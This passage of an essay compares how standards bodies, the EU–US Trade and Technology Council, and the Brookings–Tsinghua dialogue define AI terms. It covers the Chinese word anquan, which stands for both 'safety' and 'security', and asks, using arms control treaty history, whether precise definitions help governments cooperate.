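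The committee completed the standard a few months before ChatGPT appeared, and soon needed terms for generative AI. A draft amendment from ISO/IEC (2025) adds 17 entries, including "prompt", "foundation model" and "large language model". It defines "transformer", the type of neural network behind most current language models, twice. One definition requires a mechanism that weighs the relationships between parts of the input, and the other requires both an encoder, which processes an input, and a decoder, which produces an output. Many well-known language models have only a decoder, so they would fit only the first definition. Members voted on this draft until November 2025. Work on another amendment had already begun in October, according to *Information technology*, a project page of the German standards body DIN.

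### The EU–US list

The EU–US Trade and Technology Council, a forum for ministers, released its first list of AI terms in May 2023. The list, *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence*, has 65 terms, with columns for a European definition, an American definition and a final version, though some cells are empty.

The experts combined two definitions of "adversarial machine learning", for example. The European source defined the term as an input designed to make a model fail, such as a road sign with stickers that a car misreads. The American source defined it as the study of such attacks and of how to build models that resist them. Under the combined definition, the term could mean either the attack or the research on defending against it. A year later, the experts narrowed the definition to the research.

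The experts left out terms that legislators were still defining, to avoid interfering. This kept the list uncontroversial but excluded the terms on which agreement would have mattered most. "AI system" was missing until the second edition of April 2024, according to Nextgov's *US, EU update shared AI taxonomy, unveil new research alliance* (2024). By then the OECD had settled the definition, and the experts adopted it word for word.

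For that edition, the EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council asked outside experts for comments and received 34 submissions. The working group added 13 terms and amended 24. Nobody commented on 24 of the original 65 terms, which the group took as evidence of an emerging consensus, though it may equally reflect a lack of interest in those terms.

The list also shows that American usage is inconsistent. Its definition of "autonomy" comes partly from a Department of Defense source on testing, and requires that a system can respond to situations that nobody programmed or anticipated. A loitering munition that dives at any radar signal does only what its makers programmed, so it would not be autonomous under this definition, although the Pentagon's directive classes it as an autonomous weapon.

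### Two glossaries for the United States and China

The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) have held unofficial talks on AI and national security since 2019. By June 2026 they had met 14 times, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). Each side's experts wrote their own definitions so that the other side could see what they meant. The two sides did not try to agree on common definitions.

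Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) is the American half. It draws on government publications where possible, but its definitions have no official status. The experts published it in August 2024, then added nine terms in March 2025 and one, apparently "dual-use technology", in January 2026. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025) says that the two sides proposed 20 risk terms at a meeting in Munich in February 2025 and each defined nine of them.

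China Daily overstated the result when it described it as a shared glossary that provides a common framework. In the same article, Dong Ting, a Tsinghua fellow who took part, described the aim more modestly, as understanding "why we define things differently".

Some of the American definitions are unusual enough to need this kind of explanation. The glossary uses "existential risk" for an event that would permanently harm at least 20% of the world's population, or make half of the world's infrastructure or liveable environment unusable. Researchers normally use the term only for human extinction or a collapse from which humanity could never recover. A Chinese official who knew only the usual meaning would think an American using the glossary's definition meant something far worse than they did.

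In the glossary, "meaningful human control" requires informed, conscious decisions, enough information about the target and context to judge whether an attack is lawful, and a tested weapon with trained operators. The United States has avoided that phrase at the CCW, so the glossary can help a Chinese reader understand an American expert but is a poor guide to American policy.

UNIDIR has also compared terms without asking governments to accept them. In 2017 it sorted definitions of autonomous weapons by whether they focus on the technology, the human role or the tasks a machine performs. The Brookings glossary takes its definition of a "robotic swarm" from UNIDIR's 2020 study. Under that definition, the robots must coordinate their actions towards a goal, so a hundred drones that each fly a separate programmed route would not count.

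The newest collections mostly reuse existing definitions. The Council of Europe's *AI Systems*, part of a handbook, draws on the convention, the OECD memorandum and the Commission's guidelines. It presents its definitions as examples from various sources.

### One Chinese word for "safety" and "security"

In English, "safety" usually means protection from accidents and "security" protection from deliberate attacks. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both. Translators can still distinguish the two, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's Chinese texts do by using *anquan* for nuclear safety and *anbao* for nuclear security. But China's government used *anquan* in its name for the Nuclear Security Summits of 2010 to 2016, so a reader could translate the term back as "nuclear safety".

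The clearest effect on an AI text is in General Assembly resolution 78/265, on "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems. The Chinese title uses *anquan*, *kekao* and *zhide xinlai* for these qualities. *Kekao* ordinarily means "reliable", which the English text lists as a separate quality. The Chinese version, which is as official as the English one, contains no separate demand that a system resist attackers, though *anquan* can include this.

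A Chinese national standards committee published the AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024. Its official English title uses "safety" for *anquan*. The risks it lists include foreign export restrictions that could interrupt supplies of chips and software. An English-speaking specialist in AI safety would not expect to find American chip controls there, but they fit easily under *anquan*, which is also the word in the Chinese term for national security. The Chinese agenda for a meeting on "AI safety" could therefore include the chip controls, even if the American side had come to discuss model testing.

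The same problem makes the British institute's change of name hard to convey in Chinese, because the usual translations of "AI Safety Institute" and "AI Security Institute" are identical. Chinese authors who write in English often use both words. Sun and Zhang (2024), both at Tsinghua, refer to "AI safety and security" in an article on the US–China talks of May 2024. Using both words avoids leaving anything out, but the reader cannot tell which kind of risk they mean.

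There is no good public evidence that *anquan* has caused a negotiation to fail. The US and Chinese governments employ skilled interpreters, and they would disagree over chips in any language. The Brookings glossary has no entry for "safety" or "security", although choosing between them for *anquan* is the best-known translation problem in the field.

### Whether shared definitions lead to cooperation

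The strongest evidence for common definitions comes from treaties that required states to count weapons. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to convert launchers for light missiles into launchers for heavy ones, but could not agree on what "heavy" meant. The Soviet Union did not accept the American interpretation, and it later deployed the SS-19, a much larger missile than the one it replaced, without clearly breaking the agreement. The SALT II treaty of 1979 defined a heavy missile as one with a greater launch weight or payload than the SS-19, so the SS-19 itself did not count as heavy.

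The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe defined weapons precisely enough for inspectors to count them. A battle tank had to weigh at least 16.5 tonnes and carry a gun of at least 75 millimetres that could turn through a full circle. The Soviet BMP-1, an armoured vehicle with a 73-millimetre gun, did not count as a tank and came under a separate limit. Each alliance could keep up to 20,000 tanks. Even so, Moscow soon claimed that some of its equipment was exempt because it had transferred three army divisions to the navy. The other parties rejected this, and the dispute lasted until June 1991.

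The history of that treaty also supports the rival view, that governments settle definitions once their interests allow an agreement. NATO and the Warsaw Pact had been negotiating over troop numbers in central Europe since 1973. They never agreed on how many soldiers the Pact had, partly because they disagreed about who counted as a soldier. Soviet policy changed in December 1988, when Mikhail Gorbachev announced large unilateral cuts. New talks began in March 1989 and produced the treaty, with all its definitions, in 20 months, although defining a tank was technically as difficult as before.

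The US–Chinese experts followed a similar order. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* reports that they had built a common understanding on human control of nuclear weapons when they had yet to write the glossary, so the glossary cannot have caused that understanding. The five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty published a glossary of nuclear terms in 2015, under China's leadership, and have not since agreed on any joint limits on their arsenals. At the CCW, states accepted a detailed characterization of autonomous weapons in September 2026 and refused to "negotiate" two months later.

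It is hard to separate these explanations by comparing many treaties. Governments that already want an agreement put more effort into definitions, so precise treaties could work better even if the precision itself did nothing. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom suggested in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that states comply with most treaties partly because they sign ones that ask for little more than they would have done anyway. High compliance with clearly worded treaties would therefore prove little about whether the wording helped.

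Whether arms control is feasible can depend more on the technology than on wording or goodwill. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Volpe compared modern weapons technologies by how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses, and by how deeply the technology is built into the economy and armed forces. They found arms control least likely where the uses look alike and the technology is widespread, because inspectors would need so much access that they would learn other secrets. AI seems to fit that description. A tank definition works because an inspector can weigh a tank, but an inspector checking whether a drone can select its own targets may have to read its software, which few armies would permit.

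Leaving terms vague can also be useful. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological agents of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification, rather than listing forbidden organisms, so it also covers organisms that nobody could have engineered at the time. The Council of Europe's drafters kept their definition of an AI system abstract for the same reason, so that it would still apply to new technology. However, vague terms make it hard for outsiders to prove a breach. The Soviet Union ran a large secret biological weapons programme for years after joining the convention.

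The best available test of the effect of vague wording comes from human rights. In *The Language of Compromise in International Agreements* (2016), Linos and Pegram studied the Paris Principles of 1991, a non-binding text on national human rights institutions. Governments usually save vague language for the points they dispute, so it is hard to tell whether the wording or the dispute caused later inaction. But governments had almost no chance to weaken the Paris Principles. Linos and Pegram checked institutions in 107 countries for 22 safeguards, and compared the safeguards that the Principles state firmly with those they leave flexible.

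Democracies and authoritarian states both followed the firm provisions closely. Authoritarian states ignored the flexible ones or made less effort on them, which suggests that a vague clause may achieve no more than leaving the subject out. The study is fairly strong evidence that wording can affect what governments do, even without legal force. But a government can establish a human rights commission more easily than it can give up a weapon. Governments also did not negotiate the Principles in the usual way, so the study cannot show whether they would have agreed to such firm wording if they could have refused it.
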